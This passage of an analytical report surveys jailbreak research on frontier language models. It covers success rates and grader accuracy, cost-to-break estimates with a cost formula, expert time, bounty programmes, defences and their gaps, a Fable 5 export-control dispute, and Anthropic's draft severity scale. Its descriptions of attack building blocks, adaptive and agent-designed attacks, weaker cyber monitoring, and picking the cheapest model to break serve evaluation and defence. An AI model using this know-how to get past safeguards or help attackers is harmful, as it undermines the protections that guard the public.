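| Fable 5 | Iterative refinement | 29.6% | 4.70% |
| Fable 5 | Persuasion | 54.1% | 0.42% |
| Fable 5.1 | Tree search | 93.8% | 8.75% |
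| Fable 5.1 | Persuasion | 71.8% | 7.63% |

The panel confirmed 3,217 of 6,840 flagged answers, or 47%. This check made the most difference for iterative refinement on Opus 4.8, where it lowered the measured success rate from about 49% to under 8%. The panel reviewed only flagged answers, so it could not catch harmful ones that the first grader missed, and nobody has checked its verdicts by hand on a large scale. Its members also disagreed widely, with the share of flagged answers judged harmful ranging from 20% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 67% for GPT-6 Astra Pro.

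Static disguises worked in only 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Many of the disguises were well-known tricks, so a 2023 rating of "easy" would be badly out of date for these models.

Franco concludes that even the best models are "reliably breakable", but that depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who would accept any of thousands of harmful answers could collect hundreds of them with this toolkit, but one who needs a particular answer would probably fail, since even the best attack failed on more than 91% of the intents. Franco also gave up on iterative refinement against Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

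Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the easiest to jailbreak. On the two attack families used against all three, its confirmed success rate was 8.19%, compared with 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5. A developer who kept the old ratings as a cautious estimate, assuming a newer model would be harder to attack, would have underestimated how often attacks succeed. However, Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model, which may account for some of the difference. The jump from 0.42% to 7.63% for persuasion seems too large to come from the new attacker alone, but only rerunning that attacker against Fable 5 could settle the question.

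Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44% of the attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When the models did answer, tree search succeeded about equally often on both, at roughly 10%. Fable 5's lower overall attack success rate is still a real advantage, because an attacker who gets no answer has failed. But that advantage depends heavily on whatever withheld the answers, and the rating would have to change if Anthropic relaxed it.

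### Agents that devise attacks

In all these experiments, people designed the method and software carried it out. AI agents can now also improve the methods. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents repeatedly rewrote existing attack programs, and their best version got past an open OpenAI safety classifier on 80% of 40 test requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) reports that attacks devised by an AI researcher agent succeeded against other AI agents 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the strongest automated search.

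The agents in *Claudini* needed access to the classifier's internals, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a hosted system. They were also better at combining ideas than at having new ones, and did much worse without a library of more than 30 earlier attacks. Publishing an attack can therefore make the next one easier to find, even if the published attack no longer works. The researchers also released the improved attacks, so later attackers don't have to repeat the search.

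### Whether the successes are real

Automated attacks need automated graders, and lenient graders overstate how well the attacks work. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) re-scored five well-known attacks on four older models. Its grader splits each harmful question into up to five smaller ones, scores how well the answer addresses each, and combines the scores. A vague answer that opens with "Sure, here is how" gets little credit. One attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 93% to 69%, and another's on Llama 2 from 94% to 66%.

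Most of the remaining successes were only partial. For attacks that succeeded more than a few times, Chu and colleagues' system classified at most a quarter of the successes as complete answers. The system was probably too strict. In a sample of 400 answers labelled by people, 255 were at least partly successful, and the labellers considered 117 of those (46%) fully successful. The system classified 48 of the 117 as only partial successes.

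A stricter definition of success makes each success more expensive. For the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the old grader counted 93% of answers as successes, while the new one rated only 14% as complete, so a complete answer would cost almost seven times as much as the old success rate implied. This could change a rating if each success costs $50, but at 20 cents the attack is still cheap. Partial answers may also be useful to someone who can fill in the gaps, and an attacker can ask again.

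A second objection is that jailbreaking can make a model less capable, an effect researchers call the "jailbreak tax". A model that has to decode a cipher or keep up an elaborate role may make more mistakes. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks and five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Averaged over the jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while the much more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed maximum thinking time.

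A highly effective jailbreak can reduce a model's accuracy very little. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated method, got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model, and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2%. Many of the other jailbreaks rarely got past the classifiers. Some complex ciphers often did, but they reduced the models' accuracy by about a third.

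These figures come from a developer testing its own products, but they are more credible because they are unfavourable to it. They may not apply to longer tasks. The tax was higher on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 acted as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40%. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on the tax for protection. Someone who rates a jailbreak as less serious because it makes the model's answers worse may have to revise that rating when a more capable model comes out, even if the jailbreak hasn't changed.

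## What it costs to break a model, in money and hours

Several organisations have measured how much money or expert time it takes to find a jailbreak that works reliably. By their figures, finding a universal jailbreak has become much harder on the best-defended models since 2024, but in July 2026 it still cost less than $300 on two other leading models.

### FAR.AI's price comparison

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's researchers split jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They avoided copying public texts word for word because they expected developers to have blocked those. Some blocks carry the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document. Others add a persona or a false claim of authority, disguise the text, or send a fixed follow-up message. The blocks can form over 100 million valid combinations,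 far too many to test.

FAR.AI's researchers instead tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 that an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) had put together. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per field and dropped it from any field where it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests per field, with the same cutoff, and then on all 72. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one field.

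| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding each | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |

Expert knowledge made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The expert didn't tailor the combinations to either model, and the expert's combinations did best in much the same fields as the random ones (correlation 0.93). The expert's skill was mostly knowing which building blocks tend to work. Someone could write that down as a short list, and an attacker with the list and the toolkit would need to try far fewer combinations.

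FAR.AI's counts are probably too low. An answer counted as a success only if all three automated graders accepted it. When members of FAR.AI's red team checked 600 answers by hand, they found the graders had wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes. If the graders missed the same share of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak would have to work about 98% of the time to score 75%. In biology, where they missed 33%, even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67%. The errors can't have been spread that evenly, because FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks on an older Grok model. Still, its failure to find any on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of good biology safeguards than it seems.

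### How the cost estimate works

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The whole search therefore cost roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak can stop after finding it, so FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding the first one.

They assumed that the attacker takes combinations from the pool in random order, tries each on eight requests and discards it if it fails on more than half. Each survivor then gets a longer test, which brings its total to 103 requests. That is enough to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The attacker stops at the first combination that passes. The expected cost is:

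Cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*N* ÷ *W*) × *R*

Here *c* is the price of one attempt, and *s* is the average chance that a combination passes the short test, so the part in square brackets is the average number of attempts per combination. *N* is the number of combinations in the pool, and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, so *N*/*W* is the number of combinations the attacker has to try. *R* corrects for near-duplicates.

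Suppose, with invented figures, that an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations survive the short test, and 20 out of 1,000 would pass both tests. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination and tries 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 combinations. Those 875 attempts cost about $44. If *R* is 1.5, the estimate rises to about $66.

The correction for near-duplicates is debatable. *R* is 1 if the successful combinations share no distinguishing building blocks, and 10 if there are ten identical ones. FAR.AI reasons that a model with ten unrelated weaknesses is more exposed than a model with ten versions of the same one. That is true, but an attacker who draws at random from this pool would find a working jailbreak equally quickly in either case. The correction makes more sense for attackers with a different pool, which might not contain the one idea that works.

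| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The choice of measure can change which field looks weakest. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI names cyberattacks as Grok 4.5's weakest field, with an average cost of $24 per universal jailbreak. But among the four fields where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks, cyberattacks have the highest estimated cost for finding just one. Perhaps many of the cyberattack jailbreaks were near-duplicates, which lower the average cost but barely change the estimate. The announcement also describes a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field, although the full results contain no universal jailbreak for biology.

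When the researchers found no universal jailbreak, a *W* of zero would have made the estimated cost infinite, so they set *W* to 3. They chose 3 because if pools like this one contained three working jailbreaks on average, the chance of finding none would be only about 5%. This gives a lower bound of about $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

That bound is rough. FAR.AI gives the same amount for both models in every field, with or without the short test. The formula should give different amounts, if only because the short test saves so many attempts. The bound also covers only a random search through these building blocks, so an attacker with a better method might pay much less.

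In other ways, the estimates are too low for a real attacker. They cover the price of the attempts but not wages or replacement accounts, and they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The ranking is more reliable than the amounts. When the researchers varied the settings of the short test, the median cost across the five fields ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Grok was cheaper to break under every setting.

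### New versions and shared weaknesses

FAR.AI also compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, and the random search found more overall on Grok 4.5. A single difficulty rating for the whole model would have hidden that jailbreaking apparently became harder in biology but not in the other fields.

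Some techniques worked in almost every field on the weaker models. The researchers measured how much individual building blocks raised the success rate in each field on Grok and Gemini, and highlighted three that helped consistently and three whose effect varied by model and field. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more fields, while the random ones usually worked in only one. A developer who found a defence against one of the broadly useful blocks could therefore make many jailbreaks harder at once.

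No combination was universal on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But FAR.AI tested only fixed attacks, not adaptive ones like Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which use each response to choose the next attempt. Adaptive attacks can succeed against well-defended models where fixed attacks fail, but they need a separate search against each target, which would have been too expensive for so many combinations and requests.

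Adaptive attacks are more successful. The best one in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* got harmful answers from Fable 5 on about 5% of requests. That is compatible with FAR.AI's result, since a method with that success rate is far from universal.

OpenAI ran a far larger search on its own system, using more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks automatically, according to its system card for the GPT-5.6 models. At a hypothetical $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. With the safeguards on, the best jailbreak let an attacker complete 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.0% when blocking was turned off. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, this jailbreak's success rate fell to zero. The GPU hours covered several methods, so the total isn't the minimum an attacker would need,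 but the results suggest that automated search alone still has limited success against this system, though human experts have done better.

### Expert hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the later one. AISI expects a beginner would need far longer.

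The times differ partly because the expert in the 10-minute test found and applied a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour test required a new jailbreak. If someone published the new jailbreak, the next attacker might need only minutes to break the model, until the developer blocked that jailbreak. AISI also did not name the models, so they may come from different companies and may not show one developer's progress.

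At a hypothetical $200 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time would cost $1,400, about a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200. The two tests covered different models, so this doesn't show that Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could be jailbroken for $1,400. Still, the difference shows why the price of a random search shouldn't be used to estimate the price of every kind of attack.

Progress has also been uneven. UK AISI usually needed much less time to find jailbreaks outside biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and in data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into their safeguards.

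According to OpenAI, AISI's latest tests, on the GPT-5.6 models, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it, without seeming to make the model less capable. In the week of 13 July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Several differences could explain this. AISI's experts could adapt their attacks, and as they worked, OpenAI showed them the exact wording of its policy, its safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, which real attackers don't see. Before releasing the models, OpenAI also worked to block the jailbreaks AISI had reported, so FAR.AI tested a strengthened system. But AISI expected that more testing would turn up similar jailbreaks.

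The seven-hour test was about biology, which developers defend most heavily, while the 2026 test was about cyberattacks and gave the experts unusual access. The 2026 result of "within hours" therefore doesn't mean that progress had stopped. OpenAI had given AISI similar access in tests of its biology safeguards, including unreleased prototypes and the option of turning some protections off. Such access helps developers find weaknesses quickly, but it makes the experts' time a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need.

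### What the bounty programmes paid for

Anthropic's bounty programmes give some idea of how long outsiders need to break a model. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype of the company's classifiers. To win, they needed one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, though the reward was $15,000, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*.

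HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in a week-long public challenge in February 2025, in more than 300,000 chats. They had to pass eight levels, each with a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do it with a single universal one. It paid $55,000 to four teams, one of which had a universal jailbreak.

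According to Jan Leike of Anthropic, quoted in The Decoder (2025), participants had spent about 3,700 hours by the time someone first passed all eight levels. Dividing the payout by those hours gives about $15 an hour, which is unlikely to be what a skilled attacker's time is worth. Some people take part for the challenge or the reputation, and most earned nothing. Anthropic decided how much to offer, so the payout doesn't measure what the jailbreak cost to find or what a criminal would pay for it.

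The hours are also hard to compare with AISI's. The 3,700 hours include the time of everyone who failed, and the winning teams may have spent only a small fraction of the total. AISI's seven hours were worked by professional specialists. An assessor could use the crowd's total to estimate how soon somebody will find a jailbreak, but a rating of how much work a skilled attacker needs should rely more on the specialists' time.

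Anthropic later announced another programme in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It asked researchers to find universal jailbreaks in an updated version of its classifiers that it had not yet deployed. When this works, the developer pays for the discovery and can block the jailbreak before anyone else reuses it.

### Defences that raise the cost

Anthropic later reported that the first generation of its classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks in its tests from 86% to 4.4%. If each attempt still costs the same, a successful jailbreak becomes almost 20 times as expensive.

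FAR.AI's tests of requests made without a jailbreak also suggest that separate filters help. On Grok 4.5, a filter blocked more than 80% of the biology requests before the model wrote anything, but none of those about explosives or cyberattacks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, a filter blocked almost all the biology requests and hardly any others. Biology was also the only field in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on either model. Partial blocking was less useful. Grok's filter stopped 39% of the chemistry requests, yet chemistry had the lowest estimated cost to break of any field.

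Filters that act before the model answers are one of several ways to build a strong defence. These filters blocked all the plain requests to Claude Fable 5. Outside biology and cyberattacks, they blocked at most a fifth of those to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on either model. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse and checks answers as the model writes them. When a check of GPT-5.6 Sol's internal activations suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the reply while another model decides whether to block it.

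OpenAI's monitoring works better for biology than for cyberattacks. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. It therefore missed cyber cases nearly four times as often, which may help explain why AISI's experts could find cyber jailbreaks in hours.

OpenAI argues that long cyberattacks give its monitoring many chances to stop an attacker. If an attack takes 50 messages and each has an independent 90% chance of getting through, all 50 will get through only 0.5% of the time. A universal jailbreak that reliably gets every message through removes this protection, so OpenAI concentrates on finding universal jailbreaks. An attacker could also retry each blocked message, unless the developer bans the account first.

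Account bans can cost an attacker more than the attempts do. In the invented example above, the attacker made 875 attempts for about $44. If accounts again cost $4 and last ten attempts each, the attacker needs 88 accounts, which cost about $350. FAR.AI's estimates leave out the cost of accounts, so they probably understate attack costs most for models whose developers watch their users closely. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky, so a jailbreak that works on a new account may fail on one with a suspicious history. But attackers can spread their work over many accounts, and OpenAI admits that enforcement against accounts is coarse and can catch legitimate security researchers.

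Quick patching raises a jailbreak's cost per day of use because attackers have less time to use it. If a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and works for 100 days, it costs $100 per day of use. If the developer blocks it after two days, that rises to $5,000. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a team that responds to new jailbreaks around the clock and tests that known ones still fail. Anthropic trained a new classifier for the same purpose after the Fable 5 report. Developers can only patch jailbreaks they know about, so private ones can stay cheap to use for much longer.

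Training can also make a new model more resistant. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share it didn't refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%, which would make getting past the model's refusals almost five times as expensive per success. OpenAI ran these tests itself, without its classifiers, so they can't show how long an expert would now need to beat the whole system.

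Sharing jailbreaks between developers could increase the money and time attackers need to transfer one from model to model. When one member of the Frontier Model Forum passes on a jailbreak, the others can test their own models and block it before an attacker tries it there. The attacker then gets one use out of the discovery instead of several. But each developer still has to turn what it learns into a working defence. Google helped found the Forum, yet its Gemini 3.1 Pro was still vulnerable to combinations of mostly public techniques that, according to FAR.AI, other developers already defend against.

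### The weakest model that is good enough

An attacker who can choose between models only needs to break the cheapest one to jailbreak that is capable enough for the task. By FAR.AI's estimates, an attacker who wants help with a chemical weapon and has a choice of the four models would pay $102 to jailbreak Grok 4.5. Doubling the cost of jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 wouldn't change that. If Grok became unbreakable, the price would rise only to $307, the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

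Even in biology, where all four models looked expensive to jailbreak, an attacker could use a different model. For instance, the public jailbreak that FAR.AI reused on DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on every biology request. An attacker who was free to choose any available model could therefore get biology help cheaply in mid-2026, although jailbreaking the best-defended models had become expensive.

This argument depends on what counts as capable enough. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would help someone build a weapon. A beginner gains little from a cheaply jailbroken model if its instructions are wrong. An attacker can use whichever model is cheapest to jailbreak for a task that many models can do, such as writing a convincing scam email, but has to pay to jailbreak a particular model if it is the only one that can do the task.

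Attackers also need to know which model is weak, and FAR.AI's leaderboard partly shows them, because it ranks leading models by how cheaply they can be broken. FAR.AI shared the full results with the companies before publication and removed details of the successful jailbreaks from the public version. Publishing the ranking was probably worthwhile, because customers and governments have no easy way to compare safeguards without one, while an attacker could learn much the same by trying a few public techniques on each model.

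Strong safeguards on the most capable models can still give defenders time. UK AISI cites outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. During such a gap, people who want a capability that only the leading models have must get past those models' safeguards, while defenders can use the same capability to prepare. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Jailbreaking an older, less capable model would not give an attacker the same help.

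When someone releases a model that is as capable as an existing one but has weaker safeguards, an attacker can immediately switch from an expensive jailbreak to a cheap one. This is true even if nobody has published a new technique and the existing model's safeguards are as strong as before. The existing model's difficulty rating would still be correct, but it would no longer indicate how hard it is to get the same harmful help.

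## The Fable 5 case and the severity scales for jailbreaks

An attacker who can get the same help from a weaker model gains little by jailbreaking a stronger one. In June 2026, Anthropic made this argument against the US government, which had restricted the company's newest models because of a reported jailbreak. The two sides had no agreed way to rate the jailbreak's severity. Within weeks, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), to help developers and governments discuss such cases.

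### Amazon's report and the export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model, and better than all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. A jailbreak that got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have given ordinary customers much of Mythos 5's capability.

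Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and Anthropic received an export control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

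Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order. It said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It also said that the flaws were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

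Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and tested other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration. It lists eight, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If that is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did little to deny them this particular help, since US export controls on Anthropic don't apply to a Chinese model.

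Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, and there is little outside confirmation. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* mentions that Katie Moussouris, a security researcher known for her work on bug bounties, talked on the podcast *Three Buddy Problem* about reviewing parts of Amazon's report. The article appears to cite her in support of Anthropic's view that the case involved routine defensive work, but it doesn't quote her assessment.

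The government's side is harder to reconstruct. *Fable 5 is back* (2026), a blog post, cites a Tom's Hardware report that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the controls were imposed. Anthropic's posts don't mention a refusal. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic would have had little reason to fix the jailbreak urgently if it considered the finding harmless.

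The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter to the company, cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That statement doesn't show how serious the jailbreak had been. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

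By then, Anthropic had trained the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Resilient Cyber writes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, independently verified this figure. Anthropic itself says only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. The technique therefore became much harder to use on Fable 5, but someone who only wanted to find those flaws may have lost very little.

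### What each side's case depended on

Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defined here as a method that very broadly bypasses the safeguards and unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. But Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. For this purpose it had begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which some customers disliked.

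The company's main objection was that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that if governments applied that standard to everyone, developers could hardly release any new models. Resilient Cyber describes a proof that supports part of this argument. Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published it in June 2026, and it shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. A rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall would therefore ban every model. But the proof doesn't establish how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much harm they do, which may have been what worried the government.

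Anthropic also described Amazon's finding as a minor intrusion into the safety margin, the band of probably innocent requests that it blocks as a precaution. This description fits the flaw-finding better than the exploit code. Anthropic's account of what Fable 5's classifiers should block lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use", meaning work that security professionals do every day but that could also cause serious harm. By Anthropic's own categories, then, the exploit code was more than a minor intrusion. Anthropic's stronger defence is that many other models could write the same code.

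Even the categories depend on what other models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse requests to find flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and counts requests to find flaws they can easily find as low-risk. A request can therefore change category when a competitor releases a better model. An assessor may then have to reconsider both how difficult a bypass is and whether it is a harmful jailbreak at all.

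### How the CJS draft works

Anthropic drafted its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | 0: no further | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
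| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | 0: a single software flaw | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | 0: it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Full marks: it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

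*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a middle step on the last axis, for techniques that a standard red-team effort could find.

The first axis, capability gain, concerns expertise in hacking. Assessors consider whether the model's answers would help an expert or only a beginner. If the model produces a long list of supposed flaws and only an expert could tell which are real, the score falls because the attacker still needs that expertise. The third axis, ease of weaponization, concerns skill with language models, and assessors score it as if the attacker already had the recipe for the jailbreak.

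This separates the kinds of attacker effort better than CVSS does with Attack Complexity. Ease of weaponization covers the effort of running a known jailbreak. Discoverability is less clearly separated because it covers both the effort of discovering a jailbreak, such as months of specialist work, and part of the effort of reusing one, such as copying a technique from a forum. Combining them is reasonable as long as the assessor rates whichever route takes the attacker less effort.

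The assessor then adds the four scores to get a level: None or Informational (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). If capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is. In Mitchell's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack, drawn from common tutorials, is CJS-0.

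Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores therefore makes some sense, because adding on a logarithmic scale corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities. If each point stood for a doubling of the expected harm, for example, a jailbreak that scored four points more than another would be 16 times as serious. The special rule for capability gain is consistent with this, because a jailbreak that enables no extra harm adds none however many attackers use it. But Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit", so an assessor shouldn't use the levels to calculate risk.

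### Judgment can only raise the level

The sum sets the minimum severity level. An assessor may raise the level if it seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has already produced something very dangerous, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no foreseeable fix; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open finding.

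This rule should make it harder for a developer to play down a finding once it has been scored. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers dispute the severity of reports and decide on their own when to update their safeguards, even when the report comes from an established organisation like FAR.AI. But a developer can still argue for a low score on each axis. A 0 on capability gain would help it most, because that removes the other three axes from the calculation.

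It is also unclear how the rule applies over time. Anthropic writes that the final level cannot fall below the "initial" score. If that meant the score from the day of the report, a rating could never come down, even after every free tool could do the same thing. The more natural reading is that the minimum applies within one assessment, so a later assessor would calculate a new score. The draft sets no date or event for reassessment.

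### What a shared scale would have settled

If Anthropic and the government had both used CJS on 12 June, they would have had to start with capability gain. On Anthropic's evidence, the gain was 0 because other models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. That would have made Amazon's finding CJS-0, regardless of its other characteristics.

The evidence for the capability gain score of 0 is incomplete. Anthropic's comparisons show that other models could match what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, but not what Fable 5 would have done if someone had used the same technique on harder code. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos 5, but its posts don't describe a test on harder code. An assessor could test whether the technique gets Fable 5 to find flaws that Mythos 5 can find but other public models can't. If it does, the score could be as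 high as 4.

A shared scale would probably have led the two sides to this test sooner by showing them which fact they disagreed about. They could have argued for weeks without settling whether the jailbreak was "narrow".

The difficulty axes would have been less useful. If the technique amounted to asking the model to fix some code, it was easy to use and should score high on ease of weaponization. Discoverability is harder to score. Almost anyone might think of such a request, which suggests the highest score, but Amazon was a trusted partner, and if it had kept the technique confidential, the draft would also allow a 0. Two careful assessors could therefore give opposite scores for discoverability on the same day.

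CJS also would not have given the government a rule for when to act. Anthropic has said that in the most serious cases, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks, it would start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirmed the severity. But it has not proposed a level at which a government should restrict a model. Officials might also distrust a rating by the company whose product they were about to restrict, and the draft doesn't specify who decides when assessors disagree.

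Resilient Cyber raises the same concern about ownership, comparing the arrangement to software vendors maintaining their own scoring system. It recommends moving the work to an independent body with wider membership. Part of the problem may be easier to solve, because Anthropic has promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks quickly and let them test its new safeguards. In a future dispute, both sides could then at least score the same evidence.

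### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate how a jailbreak's severity depends on time. Log4Shell is a critical flaw in Log4j, logging software that a huge number of Java programs used, and it became public in December 2021. In two of the draft's hypothetical examples, set in that month, a jailbroken model finds the flaw when no other tool or model can, which makes the jailbreak severe. In a third, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

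The model does the same thing in all three examples, and only the alternatives have changed. Attackers can still use Log4Shell on servers that nobody has patched, but they don't need a jailbreak to learn about it. The draft is right to exclude harm that would happen anyway from the present-day jailbreak's severity.

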